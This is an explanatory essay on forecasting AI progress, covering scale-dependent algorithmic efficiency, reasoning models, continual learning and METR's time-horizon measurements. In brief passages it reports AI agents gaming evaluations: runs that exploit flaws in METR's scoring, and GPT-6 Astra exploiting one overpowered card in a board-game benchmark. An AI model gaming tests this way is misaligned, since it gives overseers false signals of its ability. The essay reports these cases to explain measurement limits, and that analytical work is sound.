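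All of these calculations treat efficiency as a multiplier that applies to any amount of compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) challenge that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They began with a small transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and replaced its modern components with older ones. Most of the changes they tested saved less than half the compute. Together, the improvements since the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time, gave a 7.9-fold gain. This was less than the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying the separate gains, because some of the improvements overlap. Even with published estimates for changes they didn't test, the total was below 100-fold, far short of 22,000-fold.

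They then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

A difference in exponents explains why. Let T be the transformer's training compute, and suppose its reducible loss falls in proportion to T^(−q), while the LSTM's falls with the smaller exponent p. To match the transformer, the LSTM needs compute proportional to T^(q/p), so

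efficiency gain = constant × T^(q/p − 1)

If q is 25% larger than p, the gain is proportional to T^0.25, so every tenfold increase in compute multiplies it by 1.8. The measured gain therefore keeps growing as compute increases, even if nobody invents anything new.

The other scale-dependent change was in how developers divide compute between parameters and data. A 2020 study by Kaplan and others at OpenAI led developers to build very large models and train them on relatively little text. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla study showed that they should increase parameters and data in equal proportion. The old advice worked about as well in small training runs but wasted more and more compute in larger ones.

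Gundlach and colleagues extended their results to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, typical of notable models in 2023. At that scale, the move from LSTMs to transformers improves efficiency 352-fold, the Chinchilla correction adds a 3.7-fold gain, and everything else adds a 2.6-fold gain. These multiply to a total gain of about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year since 2012. The transformer and the Chinchilla correction account for 88% of that total on a logarithmic scale. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain might be only 20-fold.

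The measured rate of progress therefore depends on the starting point. If a developer trains larger transformers every year, all with the same design that always needs half the compute of a standard transformer, efficiency grows by 63% a year relative to an LSTM but doesn't improve relative to the standard transformer. A forecaster who measured progress against LSTMs could mistake the effect of more compute for a steady supply of new ideas.

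### What happens if training compute stops growing

Most forecasts use the multiplicative model described earlier, in which effective compute is A × T. Algorithmic efficiency, A, rises as researchers find better methods, whatever the training compute, T. In the scale-dependent model, A depends on T. A simple version is

A = (T / T₀)^0.79 when T is above T₀, and A = 1 otherwise

The method has no effect until training compute passes T₀. Beyond that point, every fourfold increase in compute raises efficiency threefold.

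Suppose, as in the earlier example, that compute grows fourfold and efficiency threefold each year for three years, starting from T₀. Both models fit these three years perfectly. Now suppose that compute either keeps growing or stays flat for the next three years. The table shows effective compute relative to the start.

| | Multiplicative model | Scale-dependent model |
|---|---|---|
| After 3 years | 1,728 | 1,728 |
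| After 6 years, compute still growing | 3.0 million | 3.0 million |
| After 6 years, compute flat since year 3 | 46,656 | 1,728 |

If compute stays flat, progress stops in the scale-dependent model but only slows in the multiplicative model, where efficiency still rises 27-fold. If each source contributed half of the yearly efficiency gain on a logarithmic scale, effective compute would reach about 9,000.

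Even a partial slowdown in compute growth, from fourfold to twofold a year, reduces the yearly gain by 28% in the multiplicative model, as calculated earlier. In the scale-dependent model, it reduces the gain by half, because efficiency growth slows along with compute growth. A forecast in which compute growth slows around 2029 but efficiency stays on trend may therefore overestimate progress after that.

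The pure scale-dependent case is too pessimistic because it assumes researchers find nothing new. A new design could bring a large, immediate gain at the scale developers have already reached. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that moving from LSTMs to transformers improved efficiency about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels. If compute stayed flat, progress might come in occasional jumps instead of stopping. But such designs would be harder to find, since a method that helps only in large models may show little benefit in a small experiment.

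### How strong the evidence is

The experiments behind the scale-dependence finding were small. The largest transformer had 29 million parameters, and the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the 2023 figures extrapolate the trend across about five powers of ten in compute. Gundlach and colleagues report that the two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain if the difference between the exponents is 25% larger or smaller, but this doesn't rule out a change in the trend at larger scales. Researchers have also spent far more effort tuning transformers than LSTMs, so better LSTM settings might narrow the gap between the two.

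Epoch AI also objects that capability improved considerably in the year before its review, although training compute grew little. Better data seems a more likely explanation than old algorithms working better at scale. The speedrun is also evidence against strong scale dependence, since its improvements helped models with 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters by similar amounts. But the speedrun rewards many small refinements to one design, and Gundlach and colleagues also found the gains from such refinements to be largely independent of scale.

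The case for scale dependence is therefore strongest for pretraining before 2023, especially the move to transformers. It is much weaker for recent gains from data and post-training, which the experiments didn't test. Forecasters have good reason to assume that efficiency gains would slow somewhat if compute growth slowed, but not that they would stop.

Researchers could directly test whether efficiency gains are multiplicative or scale-dependent by training complete recipes from, say, 2018, 2021 and 2025 at several levels of compute. They would train each recipe on data from its time, tune its settings separately at every scale, and compare how much compute each needed to reach the same performance. The ratio between an old recipe's compute and a new one's would stay the same at every scale if the gains are multiplicative, but widen as compute grows if they are scale-dependent. Repeating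 the runs with old algorithms and new data, and with new algorithms and old data, would show whether algorithms or data are responsible for the difference.

The largest runs would be too expensive for most academic groups, but AI companies may already have much of the evidence from their own experiments. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask for estimates of efficiency at several scales and for the training compute of models released since 2024. Epoch AI also suggests studying what happens to software progress when researchers run short of compute for experiments. Such a shortage could slow the discovery of new methods even if the methods worked equally well at every scale.

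## New architectures and training methods

A few large changes account for most of the measured gain in algorithmic efficiency, so forecasters have to estimate how often such changes will occur and how they would affect the pace of progress.

A neural network's architecture specifies which calculations feed into which, in what order, and where the adjustable parameters sit. A training method is the procedure that sets those parameters. If a new architecture or method halves the compute needed for every task, capability jumps once and then rises at the old speed. The speed changes too if a new design makes better use of each extra chip, or if developers gain something they can keep increasing, such as a form of training that has so far received very little compute.

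### The transformer

Researchers at Google introduced the transformer in 2017. The LSTM, an earlier architecture, kept a running summary of the text it processed. Each step depended on the result of the one before, so a developer with thousands of chips couldn't use them all efficiently on the same text. Details from early in a long passage also tended to fade as the network updated its summary.

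The transformer uses attention instead. For each token, the network computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with the keys of that token and the ones before it, converts the matches into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of those tokens' values. In "Maria gave Tom the keys because he was driving", the token "he" can draw mostly on "Tom". During training the whole text is available, so the chips can process all its tokens at once.

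Transformers were already more efficient than LSTMs at the scale used in 2017, and the experiments described above suggest that their advantage grew with compute. The new design therefore raised both capability and the return on further spending. No other architecture has replaced transformers. According to TechRadar's *Quote of the day by computer scientist Judea Pearl*, GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 models still use the same kind of architecture. The next large change was in training methods.

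### Reasoning training and longer inference

OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Developers build such a model by taking a language model that can already write passable step-by-step solutions and training it with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model learns to write much longer solutions, so each answer takes more inference compute.

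Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* compares o1 with GPT-4o, its likely predecessor. o1 did far better on graduate-level science questions and school competition mathematics, although OpenAI hadn't used much more compute to train it. Developers could now increase two more inputs: the compute for reinforcement learning, a one-time expense for each model, and the compute used to produce each answer, which is an ongoing expense.

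### Whether progress accelerated

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress had sped up on four measures. These were the ECI, the logarithm of the time horizon measured by METR (an organisation that evaluates AI systems), an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML. The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure.

| Curve | Score at time t | Future pace if the curve holds |
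|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning models and others | Constant, at the reasoning models' rate |
| Piecewise line | One line, or two with a break between them | Constant after the break |
| Log-augmented | a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Keeps rising |
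| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Grows by the same factor each year |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at t₀ |

A flexible curve can fit past data closely and still predict badly, so the researchers scored each curve on data they had held back. They fitted it to the early models, measured its prediction error over the next six months, then added another observation and repeated this.

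Separating reasoning models from other models gave the best predictions across the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models showed a one-off jump and then a trend two to three times as fast as that of other models. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that reasoning models gained 14 points a year on the ECI, compared with 6 for other models. On its fitted lines, reasoning models began about 5 points higher, equal to roughly nine months of progress at the slower rate. If the slower trend had continued for two more years, the gap would have reached about 20 points, mostly because of the steeper slope for reasoning models.

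The exact rate is uncertain because several other curves that bend upwards predicted nearly as well on each measure. Epoch AI counted a curve as close to the best if it ranked first in at least 5% of trials that left out one observation or a tenth of the data. Curves that are hard to tell apart on past data can imply very different futures, since the reasoning split continues at a steady pace while the hyperbolic curve reaches infinity on a particular date.

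The test also can't show which change caused the acceleration, because developers began to use more inference compute, more reinforcement learning and written-out reasoning within a few months of each other. Epoch AI's earlier *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimated that the ECI's growth rate rose by 90% in April 2024, five months before o1-preview came out. Either that date is slightly off or something besides reasoning models contributed.

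WeirdML showed no acceleration: a single line fitted its data best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code on this benchmark and can't use outside tools, a setting that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on. But the data cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so the test could easily have missed a change. The three measures that did accelerate all depend heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers. They are good evidence of faster progress in those fields, but much weaker evidence for work that is hard to mark.

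### Whether part of the gain was temporary

Compute for reinforcement learning could grow faster than total training compute only because it started as a small share of the total. Suppose it makes up 1% of a developer's training compute and grows tenfold every six months, while total training compute doubles. Its share then grows fivefold every six months, from 1% to 5% to 25%, and would reach 100% after about 17 months. After that, compute for reinforcement learning can grow no faster than the total. In May 2025, Epoch AI warned in *How far can reasoning models scale?* that this point might be only a year away, after which growth would fall to about fourfold a year.

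Some forecasters expected progress to slow soon. The essay *METR Time Horizons*, from early 2026, estimates that the time horizon had been doubling every 3.5 months, compared with every seven months before 2024, and predicts a return to the slower pace in 2026 or 2027. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo argued similarly that a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not.

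If the time horizon doubled every 3.5 months for only two years, models would stay about two years ahead of the old trend after the pace returned to normal. Those two years would multiply the time horizon by about 116, compared with about 11 at the older pace.

The 2026 data don't show the predicted slowdown. Claude Fable 5 set a new ECI record in June and scored within a point of Epoch AI's line. No model in the same data had beaten it by the end of August, but short pauses are common. The record rose by only 0.3 points between August and October 2025, then by almost three in November.

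A real change would also be slow to show up in the index, so a few months of ordinary-looking scores can't rule out a slowdown. Epoch AI's line implies a record of about 168 in mid-November 2026, with a 90% interval from 164 to 174. If progress had dropped back to 6 points a year in June, the record would have reached about 164.5 by then, just inside that interval.

Evidence from inside Anthropic points to further acceleration. METR estimates that the company's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). METR measured this on Anthropic's own version of the ECI and was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9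 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and that including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4.

Outsiders cannot easily check these figures. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concedes that the public models alone would also fit a single step up with no change in the rate. The case for a faster rate rests on Anthropic's unreleased models.

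The prediction that progress would slow in 2026 therefore looks wrong so far, though the reasoning behind it may still hold. Lorica reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with research. That help could be hiding diminishing returns from scaling up reinforcement learning.

### Continual learning and memory

Continual learning is the ability to keep improving from experience after the original training. Current models largely lack it because developers freeze their parameters before release. Mint's *Who should be held liable for the harms of self-evolving AI?*, published in October 2026, points out that nothing a released model reads or hears from its users changes those parameters. A new employee learns a company's habits within months, but a model starts each job with the same parameters and relies on the text in its context. With continual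 learning, a model could learn such skills on the job, without developers building a training environment for each one.

Memory is the narrower ability to store information from earlier work and find it again. Today's systems keep recent text in the context window (the text a model can process at once) and write notes for later. Long contexts take a lot of computation because attention compares each token with all those before it, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the comparisons. The essay *Continual Learning* discusses a proposed definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across the full range of cognitive abilities. The essay reports that, by this definition, AI had made essentially no progress on long-term memory storage.

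A high score doesn't show that a system has learned from experience, since it might have been good at the task from the start. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, separate the two by running each system twice on the same series of problems. In one run it keeps its experience from earlier problems, and in the other it starts afresh each time. Then

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

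A system that scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it has a gain of 25%, because it gained 15 of the 60 points it was missing. In one of the six tasks, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with confusing table names. It scores higher if it makes fewer exploratory searches, so remembering how the tables work helps. Halfway through, the tables get new names and formats, and the agent has to discard some of what it has learned.

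The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in the context window, gained 25.4%. Software designed to manage memory mostly did worse. ACE, one of these systems, cost more than any other and gained only 8.6%. Another, Mem0, did as well as keeping the full history in context when both used GPT-5.4. Asawa and colleagues found that stored notes often preserved false generalisations and outdated beliefs. They didn't test methods that update a model's parameters.

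Newer models are better at learning from their own notes. In Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, models repeatedly play an obscure board game with 21 objectives, which takes an experienced person two to four hours per playthrough. Epoch AI scores only the last two playthroughs of each run, and measures learning by comparing runs of ten playthroughs with runs of two. In the first tests, the extra practice made no measurable difference or lowered scores. By October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives with the extra practice in one setting, and other leading models completed two to three more.

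GPT-6 Astra now scores above the median human player on this test. At first it did this partly by exploiting one powerful card, which Epoch AI then banned. The results show real learning on a single game over a few dozen hours of play, but that is far from learning a profession over several years.

Updating a model's parameters might allow deeper learning, but it risks catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material damages old skills. Mint describes a 2025 experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which models wrote training notes and used them to update their own parameters. One small model went from solving none of a set of test puzzles to solving over 70%. The essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* uses recent research to argue that this approach may be closer to working than most people assume, provided it scales.

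Researchers disagree about how much depends on continual learning. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article on the news site Transformer, reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel considers the lack of it a major bottleneck that AI companies won't remove within a few years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed. Dario Amodei replied that the problem may be easier than it seems, and his colleague at Anthropic, Sholto Douglas, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Models have since become better at using notes, but released models still have frozen parameters, so Douglas's prediction has at best partly come true.

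Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, goes further than Patel. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, the two researchers say the world is too complex for any fixed model, so an agent has to keep updating what it knows. Sutton also thinks catastrophic forgetting can be solved.

Kokotajlo, by contrast, doubts that AI needs human-level continual learning to automate AI research. In the AI Futures Project forecast, he suggests that large files of notes, regular updates to the parameters and quickly built training environments might make up for the lack of it. This seems plausible for AI research, where the same company owns the models, the training data and the computers. A model deployed at another company would have fewer of these substitutes.

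### Data efficiency and world models

Data efficiency is another name for the sample efficiency discussed earlier. In the scaling law above, a tenfold improvement would have the same effect as ten times as much text. Developers would also need fewer resources to teach models new skills. *Large language models are general but not that general* describes how developers now prepare text for each field they choose and often build environments for a narrow set of tasks, while people handle a wider range of tasks with far less reading and practice.

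Kokotajlo names data efficiency and continual learning as the two most plausible limits of current methods. He suggests that a developer might compensate by training one model on the experience of all its deployed copies. A million copies that each learn slowly might together collect enough examples, at least for common tasks. Rare situations would remain a problem because even a large number of copies would encounter few of them.

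A world model predicts how an environment will change after an action, so an agent can test a plan before carrying it out. For example, a robot could predict that pulling out the bottom box will bring down the stack. Language models have learned a lot about cause and effect from text, but pretraining rewards them only for predicting the next token. The essay *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* treats learning from video and planning at several levels of detail as separate problems that researchers must solve first. TechRadar describes a related criticism by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who thinks current systems rely on statistical patterns and don't understand causes.

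Sutton and Javed warn that a world model, like any simulator, will be much simpler than the real world, so a model trained only in simulation would still need to correct its predictions from experience. On this view, a world model can't replace continual learning.

Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, thinks the missing pieces are more ordinary and consist of specialised know-how, "plumbing, and experimentation" (Raj 2026, *Superintelligence is arriving*). His main example is the Riemann hypothesis, which a mathematician at Anthropic proved with Claude in November 2026. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain software for checking proofs, certified the proof as correct. The proof is strong evidence that current methods can produce original work. But it provides little evidence about world models or learning on the job, because mathematics doesn't require physical prediction and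 a computer can check every step.

### Three ways to forecast breakthroughs

The simplest forecast extends the past trend and assumes that future breakthroughs will add as much as past ones did. This works well when many modest advances average out. But large changes are rare, so the result depends on which years the forecaster includes. The best ECI score rose by about 11 points a year between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a period with one major change in training. Extending that average for three years adds 33 points. Using the rate for reasoning models instead would add 42 points, and using the older rate would add only 18.

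Another approach gives breakthroughs an arrival rate. Kokotajlo raises this possibility when he asks whether to model new paradigms as a yearly chance of changing the trend's slope. If breakthroughs arrive independently at an average rate of r a year,

chance of none in t years = e^(−rt)

If breakthroughs come once every five years on average, r is 0.2, and the chance of none in five years is e^(−1), or about 37%. The chance of exactly one is also about 37%, and the chance of two or more is about 26%. A five-year forecast should therefore allow for a substantial chance of no breakthrough. A long wait does not make a breakthrough overdue, because under this formula the chance of one in the next five years is the same however long ago the last one came.

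The weakness of this method is that nobody knows how often breakthroughs occur. The transformer and reasoning models arrived seven years apart, and two events are far too few for a reliable average. The chance of no breakthrough in five years is 19% if they come every three years on average, and 61% if they come every ten. The rate could also change as AI takes over more research. A forecaster using this method has to start from the slower progress between breakthroughs, because the long-run average already includes the effect of past breakthroughs.

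A forecast can treat a breakthrough as a requirement for a milestone, so that the milestone arrives only once the general trend is high enough and researchers have made the breakthrough. For example, if the trend would reach a milestone in three years, but the milestone also needs one breakthrough that arrives at a rate of 0.2 a year, there is a 45% chance that the breakthrough comes within those three years. The median date for the milestone moves only from three years to 3.5, but there is a 10% chance that the milestone takes more than 11.5 years. If it needs six independent breakthroughs, each arriving at that rate, the median moves to about 11 years.

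*Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* lists six such problems and argues that language models have made no progress on any of them. The board-game results contradict this for continual learning, at least on a small scale. They also suggest that this ability is improving gradually, which fits poorly with a model in which the problem stays unsolved until a single breakthrough solves it. Some forecasters present several scenarios. The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, for example, describes four, ranging from stalled to accelerated progress.

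Extending the trend is the most reasonable way to forecast benchmark scores over the next year or two. Over longer periods, forecasters can use an arrival rate for breakthroughs to widen the range. A missing requirement matters more for milestones such as the full automation of a job, and forecasters can account for doubt about whether the requirement is real. In the example above, someone who thinks it 40% likely that the milestone needs the breakthrough would put the chance of reaching it in three years at 60% + 40% × 45%, or 78%. Someone who thinks it 80% likely would put the chance at 56%.

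## Agentic autonomy and the length of tasks AI can complete

An AI can take over a whole job only if it can complete long tasks with little help, which depends heavily on reliability. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observes that AI agents often have the skills for each step but struggle to string many steps together. Because errors compound, as in the 20-step example above, halving the error rate per step roughly doubles the number of steps an agent can complete with the same chance of success.

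Agents that work longer unaided can take over more of the research that produces the next model. Suppose a researcher spends ten minutes checking each result and setting the next task. The researcher can keep two agents busy if each works for 20 minutes at a time, and 12 if each works for two hours. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian account of OpenAI's internal data, reports that by mid-October 2026 more than two thirds of the company's researchers ran at least four agents at once, and over a tenth ran at least 16. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes the loop that could follow, in which a company that hands coding and experiments to its AI gets the next model sooner, and that model takes over more of the work.

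Autonomy also helps fund compute, because customers will pay more for an agent that finishes a job than for one that needs constant correction. In early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* noted that time horizons, effective compute and AI companies' revenue were all growing about tenfold a year, but judged the similar rates more likely to be a coincidence than the result of a close causal link.

### How METR measures the time horizon

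METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The tasks METR uses come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score them. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes METR's procedure. METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can, and defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times. The AI attempts each task six times, with much the same instructions and tools as the professionals. Reviewers look for runs in which it exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work.

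METR next fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve to the AI's results. It can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^β)

Here t is the time a skilled human needs for the task, H is the 50% time horizon (the task length at which the chance of success is 50%), and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. On the same curve, the 80% time horizon is H × 0.25^(1/β).

METR first estimated GPT-5's 50% time horizon, H, at 2 hours 17 minutes. If the success curve's slope, β, is 0.8, the 80% horizon is 24 minutes, close to the 25 minutes METR reported. On the same curve, GPT-5 has a 27% chance of completing a task that takes a person eight hours. A model with a two-hour horizon can therefore complete some day-long tasks and still fail a fair number of half-hour ones.

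The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the AI runs. When agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of a given length, and the rate on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

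### Results from 2019 to 2026

METR's first results, in March 2025, showed that the length of tasks AI could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. GPT-2 could complete tasks of about two seconds, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet could complete tasks of about 50 minutes, according to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*.

In January 2026, METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and removed some flawed ones (METR, 2026). The estimated long-run doubling time stayed at 196 days, but it fell from 165 days to 131 for models since 2023 and from 109 days to 89 for models since 2024. This moderate change of tasks lowered the estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, and both shifts made the recent trend steeper.

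| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | March 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |
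| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 update | about a working week | |

The first four rows are from the January revision. The intervals widen further down because those models failed too few tasks to show where success drops off. When a model solves most of the hardest tasks, its 50% point could lie almost anywhere beyond them, which is why Understanding AI warned against reading much into the record set by Opus 4.6.

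The suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR timed people on only five of them and estimated the length of the others. METR (2026) also found that modelling choices for long tasks affect its estimates. For example, capping task lengths at eight hours would lower the 50% horizons by 10–15%.

METR published a lower bound on the length of tasks Mythos Preview can complete and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it used. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* describes how the result still spread online as a sign of takeoff. METR had already said in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that it needed longer tasks.

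*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) introduced those tasks in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, on the new suite, GPT-6 Astra can finish work that takes a person about a week, and that the horizon is still doubling about every 3.6 months.

METR has also tried measures without a ceiling. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which a human and an AI achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the AI achieves more for the money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports a trial on the NanoGPT speedrun, where human work costs very roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. Six models had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%, while the apparent gains of two older models turned out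 to be noise. The test was hard because the speedrun was already highly optimised when the agents started.

### Extrapolating to a month of work

If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate,

time to reach a target = doubling time × log₂(target / current horizon)

A working month is about 167 hours, so going from 16-hour tasks to month-long tasks takes log₂(167/16), or about 3.4, doublings. At 105 days per doubling, which lies between METR's two recent estimates, that would take 355 days, or about one year from Mythos Preview's test in March 2026. At the old rate of one doubling every seven months, it would take about two years.

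The starting point is nearly as uncertain as the growth rate. At the latest rate of 105 days per doubling, AI would reach month-long tasks in about 15 months from the bottom of Mythos Preview's interval, or five and a half months from the top. From GPT-6 Astra's 40 hours, a month of work is 2.1 doublings away, or about seven months. Comparing the 16-hour and 40-hour figures would not give a reliable growth rate, because METR used different tasks for them and the earlier figure was only a lower bound.

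### Whether growth is exponential or faster

Some forecasters expect the length of tasks AI can complete to grow faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, used such a curve. One argument for faster-than-exponential growth is that long tasks depend on general skills such as planning and recovering from mistakes, so an agent that can manage a one-month project may need to learn very little more to manage a two-month one. Another is that AI will speed up AI research.

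Steady doubling and accelerating doubling give similar forecasts at first, then diverge. Suppose the horizon is 16 hours and the next doubling takes 3.5 months. If every doubling takes that long, the horizon reaches about eight working years after 35 months. If each doubling instead takes 10% less time than the last, the horizon becomes infinite after 35 months.

METR fitted exponential, linear and hyperbolic curves to data on models up to March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better. It also rejected a logistic curve, which would level off, because there is no sign of levelling so far and small changes in the early data would greatly change the predicted ceiling. But that comparison predates most reasoning models, and Epoch AI's later test of eight curves, described above, could not rule out some that grow faster than exponentially.

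*AI 2027*'s curve reached an 80% horizon of four hours only a few months too early, though in August 2025 the evidence seemed to count against the scenario. That month, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gave GPT-5's 80% horizon as 25 minutes, and a commenter replied that the curve required four hours by the end of the year. *The Real World vs the Graphs*, by Ramez Naam, puts Claude Mythos Preview at four hours on METR's 80% chart in early 2026, much closer to the curve than the commenter expected.

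Part of the speed-up since 2024 may come from measuring AI ability by how long tasks take humans. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for the AIs hardly rose between tasks that take humans about two minutes and tasks that take 30. Extending the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. Models crossed the easier range between GPT-4 and the first reasoning models, so the horizon would have risen faster then even if ability was improving at a constant pace.

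This can't account for everything, because o3 was already past the easy stretch, at two hours, in April 2025. Mythos Preview reached 16 hours eleven months later. That is three doublings, or one every 3.7 months, though the interval for Mythos Preview is wide enough that the doubling time could be anywhere from 2.3 to 5.3 months.

Commenters on *METR Time Horizons* noticed in February 2026 that the 80% horizon had gone back to growing more slowly after o3, while the 50% horizon grew rapidly. Some METR staff suspected that noise had inflated the recent 50% figures. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon of four hours makes a lasting slowdown unlikely.

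Current evidence fits a change to a faster exponential around 2024 better than steadily shrinking doubling times. The doubling time was about 3.5 months in early 2026 and about 3.6 in November. If each doubling had taken 10% less time than the last, it should have fallen to roughly 2.6 months by then. But estimates averaged over two years would be slow to show such a decline, so forecasters can't rule out shrinking doubling times.

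### Tidy tasks and real work

The most common criticism of METR's graph is that each task is self-contained and comes with clear instructions, while most work depends on earlier conversations, familiarity with a project and other people's preferences. METR scored its longer tasks for "messiness" on a 16-point scale. Second Thoughts points out that the average was 3.2 and that no task scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Agents did worse on messier tasks even within this narrow range.

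Automatic scoring also overstates how well the agents perform. When METR had people judge the whole result, success rates dropped substantially. Code that passed the automatic checks often had too few tests of its own, poor formatting or other flaws that a software team would have to fix before using it.

Witkin's *Against the METR graph* concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of knowledge workers. Few tasks involve scarce resources or penalize a single mistake, none involves working with others, and the human completion times come from what Witkin calls a small, biased sample of METR's peers. *How to game the METR plot* adds that only 14 tasks were in the one-to-four-hour range, where the best models of 2025 scored. The topics of these tasks were public, so a developer could raise its model's score by training on similar problems,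 perhaps without meaning to. One reply was that the case for exponential growth rests on six years of data and on similar trends in other datasets, not on those few tasks.

The evidence for that reply is fairly strong on the rate of progress but weak on the level. METR compared nine benchmarks in fields including mathematics, robotics, computer use and self-driving, and found rates of improvement broadly similar to its seven-month doubling, but very different horizons. METR (2026) puts horizons 40 to 100 times lower for computer tasks that depend on vision than for software, and estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. On another benchmark, SWE-Lancer, the price of a programming job didn't predict whether a model could do it, and METR could not explain why.

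Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that nobody has data for 95% or 99%. METR replies that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, all very short, and that a few broken ones could spoil the result. If the 50% horizon is 16 hours and the 80% horizon is four hours, METR's curve (with β = 1) puts the 99% horizon at roughly ten minutes. Employers may be content with the 16-hour figure if they can easily check the work, but otherwise they need something closer to the ten-minute one.

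### Task length in real use

OpenAI and Google have begun to publish how often agents succeed on work that their staff assign. In October 2026, agents at OpenAI completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% of the time at writing software to run and serve models.

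Naam compared these records with the benchmark trend in November 2026. At 80% success, he puts the real-use horizon at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the agents' tools. Horizons inferred from the ECI and METR's data were 41 and 33 times longer. Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

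Forecasters had expected some gap. METR's human testers start each task without knowing the project, and an expert who knows it might finish up to ten times faster, so a task that METR counts as ten hours long could take an OpenAI researcher one hour. Messier tasks and stricter judgement of success could plausibly explain the three- or fourfold difference that would remain.

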